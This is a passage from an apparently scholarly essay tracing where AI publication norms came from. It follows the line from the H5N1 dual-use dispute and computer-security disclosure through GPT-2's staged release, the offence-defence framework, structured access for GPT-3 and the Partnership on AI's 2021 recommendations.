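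The board's hardest case came in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In December the board asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The next month leading flu researchers suspended such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

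The attempt to remove the details failed. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, flu researchers and public-health officials favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a practical way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. In March the board changed its advice after reviewing revised versions, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to *Science*. Both papers were in print by the end of June, nine or ten months after submission.

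The board's first recommendation weakens one piece of evidence for FHI's influence. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2 fits the idea of information hazards partly because the company published its method and withheld the weights. Seven years earlier, without needing Bostrom's categories, the board had proposed much the same division, in which the scientists would publish their findings but withhold what an imitator would need.

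The US government adopted formal rules after the dispute. In March 2012 it began reviewing the research it funded for dual-use research of concern, which it defined by a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and seven types of experiment. In 2014 it gave universities their own duties. It issued a broader policy in May 2024, which took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. He told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful or easier to transmit, until a new policy was in place. He also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

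These biosecurity rules work mainly through grants, and they apply to a project before it starts as well as to its results. In 2019 OpenAI had no public funder with this sort of power over it and no national board to ask, so the rules could hardly have been applied to it, though it could still adopt biologists' practices.

### Security arguments on both sides

Shevlane and Dafoe traced the origins of the arguments about GPT-2 and found that AI researchers had borrowed heavily from computer security. Both worked at FHI at the time, so they had no obvious motive to play down the institute's part. They were arguing that AI researchers should stop relying on a single analogy, which may have led them to notice security language more than other kinds. But the documents from 2019 support their finding.

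Some writers, including Jeremy Howard, used the analogy to support delay. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard compared an unannounced release to a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare. He estimated that another organisation would need about $100,000 and at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2, which he thought gave others useful time to prepare. He also worried that withholding the model would leave smaller groups without the tools to defend themselves.

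Researchers at the security company Endgame, some of whom had helped to write the 2018 report on malicious use, responded to GPT-2 within about a week. In Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, they defended their record of publishing tools that attackers could use. One of these tools disguised malicious software from AI-based virus scanners, and they had published it with the best defence they knew. They recommended responsible disclosure, with early notice to those affected and a generous delay. But they also recognised that these rules don't fully address convincing fake text, because it attacks human perception and there will always be "unpatched" people who are new to the internet. For models that can produce such text, they wanted outside review before release, which is closer to what biologists do.

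OpenAI's own analysis used many concepts from computer security, the field from which it took both a name for its delay and a reason to end it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's technical report on the release, sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for well-funded groups such as those that work for governments. Solaiman and colleagues thanked Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, for comments. They also rejected "security through obscurity" as a future policy, arguing that OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and that anyone determined enough could copy it.

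Most of the other developers who used security arguments wanted openness. Rowan Zellers wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that security researchers study attacks by building them, and that Grover, his team's fake news generator, was the best available model of the threat. Its largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could afford something bigger. Salesforce announced the full release of its model, CTRL, in *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* and said that, as in information security research, such tools had to be accessible so that people could guard against misuse. Aaron Gokaslan, who copied GPT-2 at Brown University, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosure, and used this to criticise OpenAI for waiting much longer.

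Biology also supplied an argument for release. In *CTRL*, the 2019 paper on Salesforce's model, Keskar, McCann and colleagues cited "Self-censorship is not enough", David Kaiser and Jonathan Moreno's *Nature* article of December 2012, the year of the H5N1 dispute. Keskar and colleagues took from it that voluntary moratoriums had historically failed to control technologies with many uses. They therefore released everything, but first asked outside experts to review the decision, tried to foresee malicious uses and planned to monitor what people did with the model. They credited this approach to work on "responsible innovation", a field that studies how scientists can anticipate the effects of their research, and one of the papers they cited was Brundage's, from 2016. This gives some support to the suspicion that his ideas about release came partly from his doctoral field and not from FHI.

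Computer security explains the vocabulary of the GPT-2 debate far better than FHI does. It doesn't explain as well why OpenAI withheld the model, because people using the same vocabulary reached the opposite conclusion. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the concepts borrowed from computer security were especially well suited to arguing for prompt and full disclosure. Something else must have made OpenAI cautious, and one plausible reason is a belief that much more dangerous models were coming.

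AI researchers who borrowed the language of computer security did not always adopt its procedures. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) compares much recent research on the security of language models to "gray hat" hacking, in which someone breaks into a system without permission in order to improve its defences. Most of the language model researchers have no mandate from the organisations whose systems they probe.

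### GPT-2 against each set of rules

The table shows what a developer would do under each approach. The entries for FHI's three ideas are inferences, because Bostrom and his colleagues gave no timetables.

| Approach | Length of delay | Who hears first | Full release afterwards? | If no patch exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Fixed in advance, often 90 days | The vendor | Yes | Publish at the deadline |
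| Dual-use review in biology | As long as the review takes | Funders, institutions and expert advisers | Usually, sometimes without the methods | Leave out details, or don't do the experiment |
| Information hazards | No set length | People who can use the information safely | Depends on the harms and benefits | Stronger case for withholding |
| Unilateralist's curse | Until the group has reached a view | Others able to release | Only if the group favours it | No separate rule |
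| Differential technological development | Until a defence is ready | People building the defence | Once the defence works | Wait longer |
| What OpenAI did with GPT-2 | Nine months, not fixed at the start | Journalists, then research partners | Yes | Released it with detection still unreliable |

At the end of the process OpenAI behaved like a security researcher, who publishes at the deadline whether or not anyone has a patch.

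The beginning of the GPT-2 release looks quite different from coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw in someone else's product to the one party that can repair it. OpenAI had made the hazard itself, and no vendor could repair the public's trust in written text. The company talked to firms that disinformation campaigns might target, but it had no equivalent of a bug report to send them. According to Zellers, it gave journalists a demonstration of the full model while researchers working on defences got only a weaker version. A security team would break its own rules if it showed a flaw to reporters before telling the vendor. Solaiman and colleagues later found some people discussing online how to misuse GPT-2, and attributed this to the media attention.

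The closest match in the table is the H5N1 case from biology. In both cases, a review of uncertain length held back the details for about nine months, found no lasting reason to withhold them, and ended in full publication. OpenAI also negotiated agreements to share sensitive material with a few chosen institutions, which the flu researchers had been unable to do. Solaiman and colleagues looked to biology for ways to make such sharing easier, noting that some systems for sharing genetic data vet a scientist once and then allow access to many collections. But the similar outcome is not evidence that OpenAI had H5N1 in mind. Its February announcement mentioned biotechnology in a single sentence and discussed security at much greater length.

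OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 before a large one, a practice with no obvious source in any row. Security researchers stage disclosure by audience, telling the vendor first and everybody else later. OpenAI did that too, but releasing models in order of size is possible only because developers can train language models in several sizes. Security researchers can't publish a weaker version of a software flaw to see what happens. OpenAI may have come up with this part of staged release itself.

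Coordinated disclosure fits AI much better when the danger is that a model can find flaws in software, because there are vendors to tell and patches to write. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public and gave it first to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the companies would use it to scan and patch their own systems and important open-source software. Differential technological development recommends the same approach, so the case doesn't show which of the two Anthropic was following. The security custom is more familiar to the companies involved.

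### FHI's own work on biology

FHI and the older traditions are only partly rival sources, because FHI's researchers drew on biology from the start. Bostrom used a pathogen's genome to illustrate data hazards, and the paper on the unilateralist's curse opens with a hypothetical in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one mentions it at a conference.

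FHI also had a biosecurity team that worked on these questions. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) applied Bostrom's term to a problem that biologists had been discussing for years. Four of the five authors, including Sandberg, were at FHI, and the fifth, Gigi Gronvall, worked on health security at Johns Hopkins University. They argued that existing rules were designed to control dangerous materials and worked poorly for dangerous information. Their cases included H5N1 and an Australian experiment, published in 2001, in which scientists trying to make mice infertile produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals.

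Their third case comes close to differential technological development in practice. In 2013 Californian researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. They published the finding but withheld the genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against the toxin. They had named the defence they were waiting for, which OpenAI never did with GPT-2. Other scientists later found that an existing antitoxin worked. Nothing suggests that the Californians got the idea from Oxford, so even the conduct most distinctive of this FHI idea can arise in another profession for its own reasons.

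Lewis and colleagues proposed that scientists should look for possible hazards before starting the work, ask how much the information would help people with good intentions and people with bad ones, and disclose it in whatever way most disadvantages those with bad intentions. The last two proposals go beyond Bostrom's 2011 paper and are very close to the question Shevlane and Dafoe asked about AI research two years later.

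Shevlane and Dafoe cited the biotechnology paper twice and thanked Gregory Lewis for his comments. They cited Bostrom's *Information Hazards* in an appendix to support the point that many harms from technology are accidents. FHI's AI researchers therefore seem to have taken at least as much from colleagues who worked on pathogens as from the institute's founding paper on the subject.

Other writers combined the sources more freely. In the 2019 article that CNAS supported, the law professor Rebecca Crootof told AI researchers that they had "no need to reinvent the wheel" and pointed them to nuclear science, the life sciences and cryptography. She also quoted a list from Bostrom's openness paper of the different things a laboratory can be open about. Crootof and Dafoe had both commented on a draft of OpenAI's February announcement, a few months after Dafoe's colleagues at FHI published their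 paper on biotechnology. Either could have told OpenAI about the biologists' experience, so if the company took a lesson from biology, that lesson may still have come through Oxford.

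## Offence–defence analysis and structured access

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages without a settled method for deciding what to publish. Solaiman and colleagues reported that weighing harms against benefits before publication had been difficult, and saw an "urgent need to develop principled decision-making frameworks". Shevlane and Dafoe, two FHI researchers, published one in February 2020, in the same paper that traced what AI had borrowed from computer security. Their framework sets out the factors that determine whether a publication does more to help people misuse it or to help people protect against misuse. Shevlane later argued that laboratories had framed the choice too narrowly, because they could let people use a model without publishing it.

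### Voice cloning, factor by factor

In international relations, the "offence–defence balance" is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Shevlane and Dafoe extended the term from weapons to knowledge. To show that some AI misuse is hard to prevent or detect, they cite a fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Their other questions also apply to this example. Suppose a laboratory has built a program that copies a person's voice from a short recording, and is deciding whether to publish it.

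Counterfactual possession means that an actor would have the knowledge even if the laboratory published nothing. An intelligence service may well employ people who could build a voice cloner. A gang of fraudsters probably doesn't, so publication would help the gang more, unless other criminals are already selling such a tool. Researchers often argue that another laboratory will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

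Attackers also need to be able to absorb and apply the research. The gang has to notice and understand it, and the publication has to contain enough detail to act on. With only a paper describing the method, the gang would still need a programmer, training data and a lot of computing power, whereas with a finished program and a tutorial it would need only a recording of the victim. Even protective work can help attackers. If the laboratory publishes a detector for synthetic speech, a fraudster can keep adjusting a fake until the detector no longer flags it.

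The same two factors apply to defenders. Banks presumably already know that criminals can fake a voice, so warning them adds little. They could learn more from the method itself if they have staff who can use it, though a large technology company might have worked it out on its own.

Shevlane and Dafoe then consider the resources for finding solutions, meaning the people and organisations who would start working on a defence because of the publication. For example, university researchers might start building detectors once they had a realistic voice cloner to test them on.

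Whether an attack can be countered depends on whether the weakness it exploits is superficial, whether anyone can detect it, and whether it would overwhelm any defence. When a fraudster imitates an executive's voice to get a company to transfer money, no small repair will remove the weakness, because people recognise one another by voice and have good reason to go on doing so. A detector might work in principle, but using it could mean monitoring telephone calls at considerable expense and flagging some ordinary conversations by mistake. The company can still defend itself by refusing to move money until someone has called the executive back.

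Spreading a solution is a separate difficulty. The owner of a website can repair it for all its users at once. A rule about calling back has to reach every finance department and family that a fraudster might ring, and people then have to follow it. Even persuading people to choose safe passwords is difficult.

Publishing the finished program therefore looks bad for security, while the case against publishing a general description is weaker. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to compare forms of disclosure in this way. Brundage and colleagues made a similar judgement two years earlier without the framework. They thought some capabilities, such as voice synthesis, might be too risky to publish in full, but that openness could help people who test security.

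### The Goldilocks zone

Publication makes the most difference to people who can use a result but could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone" and draw it as a curve. A formula expresses the same idea. Let a be the probability that an actor can apply the published work, and d the probability that the actor would have discovered it alone. If everyone who could discover the work could also apply it, publication raises the actor's chance of having a working tool by a − d. The figures below for the voice-cloning case are invented.

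| Actor | Can apply the published work (a) | Would discover it anyway (d) | Gain from publication (a − d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Organised gang | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Intelligence service | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Publication helps a wider range of people when only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery, because even very capable groups then benefit. The range also widens if the laboratory adds code that a novice can run. A new scientific insight matters most to strong research groups, code to weaker ones, and trained weights to anyone who can't afford the computing needed for training. OpenAI published GPT-2's method but delayed releasing its weights, which by this analysis mainly restrained people without much money.

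### A tentative conclusion

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that the security value of publishing AI research will be "net negative in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI automates things people do, so its misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are harder to change than software. They also doubt that detection will solve the problem. Developers of the fake-news generator Grover found that after their detector filtered out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch unless they retrained the detector on many of those articles. And defenders such as Facebook employ many AI researchers, so they may need publications less than most attackers do.

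Some research outside AI would help attackers far more than defenders if published. If scientists had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but gained little protection, because centrifuge designs don't help anyone build better bunkers.

Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of their analysis. They call it preliminary and consider only deliberate misuse, leaving accidents to an appendix and excluding wider effects such as unemployment. They also exclude all benefits of publication unrelated to security, including economic growth and scientific progress, so a paper could be bad for security and still worth publishing. They do not say how to measure the factors or weigh them against one another, so two researchers could agree about every factor in the voice-cloning case and still disagree about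 the result.

They also advise against judging a paper only by what its system can do today. Critics had objected that GPT-2 was of little use for propaganda because its text was hard to direct. Within months, other researchers had built text generators that could be directed with a headline or other instructions.

### Traces of FHI's ideas in the framework

FHI's founding papers play only a small part in the argument. Shevlane and Dafoe refer to *Information Hazards* in the appendix and cite Bostrom's openness paper in the conclusion, where they note that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories to account. Their closest models were legal scholar Peter Swire's study of when disclosure improves security and Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel's study of when governments should publish information that terrorists could use.

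Shevlane and Dafoe do not cite Bostrom and colleagues' paper on the unilateralist's curse, although their question about the whole field resembles one of its remedies, which is to look for a rule that would work well if everyone followed it. By asking it, they reject the reasoning OpenAI used in May 2019, when it treated other groups' ability to build a similar model as a reason to release its own. But the question doesn't correct the error that the curse describes, because a researcher who is too optimistic about a release will also be happy for the whole field to make the same decision. Bostrom and colleagues would have that researcher consider why others had held back. Shevlane and Dafoe are answering the excuse that one group's restraint is useless, and anyone familiar with collective action problems could have given the same answer.

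Bostrom's idea of differential technological development had a clearer influence. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those "differentially", and that the field "differentially invest" in the most beneficial projects. They use Bostrom's idea and wording without citing him, as one would expect if they had absorbed the idea from colleagues.

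### Access to a model without a copy

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that the debate about publication norms had focused too much on which information to share. A trained model is a file that people can copy, but it is also a tool. A developer can keep the file and let others use the tool remotely, limiting who can use it and how.

He thought partial disclosure worked well for facts, such as how many warheads a country has, but badly for technology with both good and bad uses. Microsoft's researchers, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might be offensive, published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model until they found a substitute for the missing code, and then they could do anything with it. No part of a model contains only the harmful uses, which is a serious difficulty for a laboratory that tries to manage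 information hazards by withholding parts.

Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use a model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model diagnosing patients could train it without medical text, or could simply refuse access to anyone who plans to use it that way. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape those limits. Developers can build some protection into software that runs on a customer's own machine, for example by encrypting the weights, but Shevlane considers this an "uphill struggle". He prefers to keep the model on the developer's computers, which allows three things that a published model does not:

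- Monitoring: the developer can see what people ask the model to do.
- Revocation: it can cut off a user who breaks the rules, because the user has no copy to fall back on.
- Revision: it can change the rules, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

Shevlane does not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and OpenAI could not take back a version once people had downloaded it.

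Shevlane thanks Bostrom, among others, for comments. He cites *Superintelligence* and a 2019 paper by Bostrom, and links the 2019 paper to the related idea of structured transparency, meaning rules about who can learn what. He does not cite *Information Hazards* or the paper on the unilateralist's curse.

### Where the GPT-3 interface came from

Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the model's weights private and, from June 2020, let customers send text to the model through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to use another.

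In his thesis, Shevlane reports how this came about. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee who had described the GPT-2 decision to him, said that the interface began in about January 2020 as a tool for the company's own researchers, who had noticed that they learned more about a large model when more colleagues could try it. People realised "pretty quickly" that it might be good enough to sell. Cameron mentioned the company's agreement with Microsoft, which had invested $1bn in 2019, and "a slight incentive to try and make some money". Robin, from the policy team, saw the interface as "some unfinished business from GPT-2".

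OpenAI publicly gave both commercial and safety reasons for offering its models through an interface instead of open-sourcing them. The first of its three reasons was that selling the technology would help pay for its work. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes the company as saying that an interface "feels inherently safer", because the company could respond if a use proved harmful. That September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. In a later comment to the American government on open weights, OpenAI described the interface as its answer when it "again faced the question" of how to release a model. According to Cameron, OpenAI used the interface as an office tool before adopting it as a release policy.

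OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to keep the weights private, and the two are hard to separate. A company can't charge for a model that anyone can download, and it can't control how people use it either. Limits on each customer's usage also served both purposes, because they hindered large-scale abuse and stopped rivals from training a copy on the model's outputs. Shevlane makes no claim about how OpenAI decided, and accepts that the protection against misuse may have been a side benefit.

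The rules for using the interface are better evidence of concern about safety. OpenAI reviewed each application before launch and refused those that were political, deceptive or too open-ended, which meant turning away paying customers. Robin thought such close oversight was rare among companies that sold access this way. Fear of bad publicity could explain some of these rules, but a company interested only in revenue would probably have written fewer of them. Safety therefore seems to have influenced the terms of access more than the decision to sell it.

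OpenAI's handling of the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 is closer to FHI's idea of attention hazards than the interface is. Cameron said that staff delayed the paper by some months and then deliberately published "a really big, dull paper". They discussed the model's weaknesses, gave little prominence to samples of its writing and, unlike with GPT-2, published no accompanying blog post. They were worried about encouraging a race towards AGI. Cameron does not use the term "attention hazard" in the passages Shevlane quotes, but a laboratory concerned about such hazards would behave this way. The worry was also common outside FHI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided in 2018 to publish less of its work, for fear of speeding up progress in AI.

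OpenAI's commercial side then undid the effect. Early customers posted examples of GPT-3 writing code, and searches for its name peaked in late July, nearly two months after the paper came out.

### Practice before theory

The idea of offering a model through a controlled interface was published before OpenAI built such an interface for GPT-3. Brundage and colleagues discussed it in 2018 as "central access licensing", and *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) repeated it, crediting them. But companies were already selling some AI services this way.

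| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By early 2018 | Companies sell image recognition and similar services through interfaces |
| February 2018 | Brundage and colleagues describe central access licensing |
| February–November 2019 | OpenAI stages the release of GPT-2 |
| January 2020 | OpenAI's researchers begin using an internal interface |
| February 2020 | Shevlane and Dafoe publish their framework |
| June 2020 | OpenAI offers customers access to GPT-3 |
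| January 2022 | Shevlane publishes his account of structured access |

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework came after the staged release that prompted it, and the theory of structured access came about 18 months after its main example. In both cases OpenAI influenced Oxford. The 2018 report may instead have influenced OpenAI. Brundage was there when the company launched the interface, and he could have brought the report's suggestions to forbid malicious uses and limit the rate of queries, though ordinary software companies had similar rules.

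The interface also changed which risks people thought worth discussing. In 2019 OpenAI worried mainly about fake text spreading online. Its rules for GPT-3 also covered medical diagnosis, extracting personal information and classifying tweets by their politics, though GPT-2 could probably have done some of these things too. Shevlane suggests that people pay more attention to a risk once they have some way to control it, which would help explain why the theory came after the practice.

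It is less clear whether either theory changed what laboratories did next. Brundage and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, commented on a draft of the 2020 paper, so the company's policy staff knew the framework before the interface went on sale. But Shevlane and Dafoe compared ways to publish research and did not propose an interface.

Other companies seem to have learned from OpenAI directly. By early 2022, Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel were selling access to similar models under very similar rules. Shevlane noticed that in many places in AI21's terms of use, the company's name linked to OpenAI's charter, so whoever drafted the terms was evidently working from OpenAI's documents.

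Shevlane's term "structured access" spread among researchers, with a change of emphasis. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) cites him and recommends structured access so that academics can examine models they can't afford to train. It proposes standard rules for granting such access, perhaps set in the United States by the NAIRR, a national programme that provides resources for AI research. Shevlane had also suggested access for outside researchers, but his main concern was to prevent misuse.

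### How well the controls worked

In April 2021 OpenAI found through its monitoring that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexually explicit stories about children. OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter. Some players complained about their privacy and about the filter, which flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Robin admitted that the company had not expected this kind of misuse. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights, it would probably not have seen the stories and could not have insisted on a filter.

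Monitoring was less effective against Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley. In the summer of 2020 he persuaded a doctoral student to run his prompts through GPT-3, and for about two weeks he posted the resulting self-help articles as if a person had written them. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Porr ended the experiment without any intervention from OpenAI. The articles' content was harmless, and they were deceptive only because of how Porr presented them, which OpenAI could not see from the text.

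An interface also gives little protection once someone else publishes an equivalent model. GPT-3 was expensive to copy, so OpenAI's rules worked for longer than the one year, at best, that Cameron expected. About two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, EleutherAI's largest public version was still only a ninth of the size, partly because a worldwide chip shortage had delayed the group's hardware.

The interface also could not stop other laboratories from learning from the GPT-3 paper how much a model could improve simply by becoming larger. In Bostrom's terms, that finding was an idea hazard, and OpenAI's restrictions on access to the model controlled only a data hazard. Leahy told Shevlane that publishing the paper had done 99.9% of the damage.

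### The case for open weights

Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2, wanted a public version of GPT-3. He expected later models to be dangerous and thought researchers without much money needed to study the inner workings of this one first. By default, the interface showed them little more than the model's text and its five most likely choices for each word or part of a word. Shevlane answers that developers could run researchers' tests for them, or give trusted researchers deeper access. That would meet much of Leahy's objection, but the company would still decide whom to trust. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* raises the related worry that such programmes could entrench inequalities between research institutions.

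The broader objection is that structured access concentrates power in the companies that own the models. Shevlane replies that someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it, but no say in how anyone else does. Wide availability may also favour people who are already powerful, since an employee can't simply start using surveillance software on the boss. In his thesis he adds that governments can regulate a few companies offering interfaces more easily than thousands of people with their own copies. This is a good argument for regulated interfaces, but it is weaker where no regulation exists. Cameron himself thought small companies shouldn't be making these decisions, though OpenAI had to for the time being.

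Some writers prefer arrangements between a closed interface and unrestricted release. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposes that developers share models under licences that forbid harmful uses, but recognises that such terms are hard to enforce. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes a range of options, including downloads that omit some components, and accepts restrictions for riskier capabilities. But it warns against overestimating what restriction achieves, citing Google researchers who published a technique for imitating artistic styles and withheld only the code.

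In 2025 OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the company planned to release an open language model, its first since GPT-2 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said customers wanted to adapt models to specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. OpenAI's commercial interests had favoured keeping its weights private in 2020, but by 2025 they also gave it a reason to publish some.

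## The Partnership on AI's publication-norms project

Some OpenAI staff hoped that withholding GPT-2 would lead the whole field to adopt publication norms. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, took up the subject within weeks. Two years later it published six recommendations in a paper that cites Bostrom once.

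### A dinner and a survey

In early March 2019, the Partnership and OpenAI held a dinner to discuss whether organisations could usefully review AI research before publishing it. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 had prompted the event, according to Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish a fictional advance that someone might misuse, such as a program that generates video or one that finds flaws in software. Each advance consisted of a paper, code, training data and a trained model.

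The guests recognised that a company withholding research may gain only a few months or years, because other laboratories could be making similar progress. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore suggested treating a refusal to publish as a delay and asking what defences people could prepare in the meantime. They used responsible disclosure in computer security as an inexact guide. Many guests also thought it easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it.

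Twenty AI researchers then answered a short survey, which Leibowicz and colleagues call unscientific. Some thought openness was best in almost every case, others favoured review before publication, and the rest preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted publication, it should use common standards rather than have each organisation design its own review. Bostrom and colleagues would also favour a common rule, but a company has a commercial reason to want its rivals to accept the same limits it does.

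Peter Eckersley, who helped write the account of the dinner, is a possible link with FHI. He had co-written the 2018 report on malicious use while at the EFF. After moving to the Partnership, he co-wrote a paper with FHI's Stuart Armstrong and Jeffrey Ding, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of a 2018 meeting on advanced AI. Armstrong had written about the unilateralist's curse, so Eckersley could easily have known the theory. But the account of the dinner contains none of FHI's three terms.

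### Two years of consultation

That June, the Partnership began a longer project led by Rosie Campbell. In a public questionnaire, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, the Partnership asked people to rate 13 possible measures on a scale from "actively harmful" to actively useful. The measures included a collection of case studies, a steering committee of experts and a campaign for governments to regulate the publication of AI research.

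Disagreement was one of the project's main difficulties. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone, 2019) argued that the field first needed to understand which beliefs led people to disagree about openness, and what new publication norms would look like in practice. Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya, who had written together about synthetic media, both contributed to the project.

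In May 2020 the Partnership held two workshops with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), which then wrote six recommendations. The institute wanted conferences to require statements about the wider effects of research and to keep a record of papers they rejected as too risky. It also suggested asking reviewers to imagine how research would affect people whose social positions differ from their own. It was concerned that a small, privileged group of researchers takes risks on behalf of everyone else. One of its main examples was a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The institute also considered the objection that new rules might create a "black market" for AI research, according to its summary of the submission.

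On its project page, the Partnership on AI described several ways to time a release. Researchers could announce a date in advance, wait until they were satisfied with the safeguards, which is close to differential technological development, or wait for a particular event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. OpenAI had given a reason similar to the last of these for its May 2019 release, and that reasoning conflicts with the theory of the unilateralist's curse.

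The page also addressed the risk that researchers who delay publication will lose credit for a discovery. The Partnership suggested that they could publish a cryptographic hash of their paper, a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing about the contents but later lets them prove they had already written it. It also proposed a pool of experts who would advise on difficult decisions under confidentiality agreements. The pool could include computer-security specialists, representatives of affected communities and science-fiction writers.

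### Six recommendations

The Partnership published its white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, on 6 May 2021. Lancaster University's records name Campbell and Joseph Lindley, a design researcher at Lancaster, as its authors. The acknowledgements credit Campbell with leading the project and the writing, and list Lindley among nine people who made significant contributions.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | What it involves |
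|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Disclose more in papers | Report the contribution and motive, the likely consequences and the computing used |
| Individual researchers | Make it normal to discuss consequences | Hold seminars and work with people in other disciplines |
| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier | Ask about them while a project is still an idea |
| Research leaders | Commend people who identify harms | Support researchers who raise problems with their own or colleagues' work |
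| Conferences and journals | Widen peer review | Judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences |
| Conferences and journals | Review risk separately | Have experts from several fields decide whether and how to publish a risky paper |

The Partnership on AI wanted the effort researchers put into discussing risks to be proportional to the advance. Researchers reporting a small improvement could cite someone else's discussion of the risks, while those reporting a major breakthrough should write their own. The Partnership asked for figures on computing partly because they show what resources other people would need to train a similar model. The figures can also be used to estimate how many laboratories could make the same release, which matters for the unilateralist's curse, but the Partnership was thinking of malicious users.

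Peer review and risk review are separate in this scheme because they require different expertise. Ordinary reviewers would judge only whether the authors had thought carefully about the consequences, while a panel from several fields would assess the dangers themselves. The Partnership warned against basing that assessment only on the risks the authors describe, since authors who feared rejection might hide the serious ones. The panel could ask authors to remove some details, stage the release, or share code only with vetted people. The Partnership expected such measures to be rare and thought it responsible to publish most research as widely as possible. It therefore mainly asked researchers to disclose more, although the project had begun with a company that was limiting its disclosures.

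### The three ideas in the Partnership's documents

The white paper cites Bostrom only once, in a discussion of how its recommendations could go wrong. The Partnership on AI worried that authors who described possible misuses might give criminals a "roadmap". It called such a description a possible "infohazard", citing Bostrom's 2011 paper for the definition. It proposed showing reviewers the whole discussion but removing the dangerous parts before publication. This is the clearest trace of an FHI idea in the project, and the Partnership used it to qualify its main proposal. The Partnership may have reached the idea without Bostrom, since the project page raises the same worry and proposes much the same solution without using his term.

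The white paper doesn't name the unilateralist's curse. The project page comes closer, with a sentence about efforts to consider when to publish "potentially hazardous information" and how poor coordination can make dangerous situations more likely. The sentence reads like a summary of Bostrom's paper on information hazards and his paper with Douglas and Sandberg on the curse, but it uses neither term.

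Campbell described the problem more fully in a podcast interview that month. Her interviewer, Harris (2021), writes in a summary, *Should all AI research be published?*, that a single team that disagrees with a norm can ignore it and so undermine everyone else's restraint, and gives the replication of GPT-2 as an example. This is the unilateralist's curse, but the remedy in Harris's summary is a minimum standard that everyone will willingly follow, with as little extra work as possible. Bostrom and colleagues would also tell the dissenting team to doubt its own estimate. Neither Harris's summary nor the white paper includes that step, which is the most distinctive part of the theory.

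The white paper also does not use the term "differential technological development". It suggests that researchers who publish risky work should mention countermeasures where appropriate, such as programs that detect manipulated images, but it does not ask them to delay publication until a countermeasure exists.

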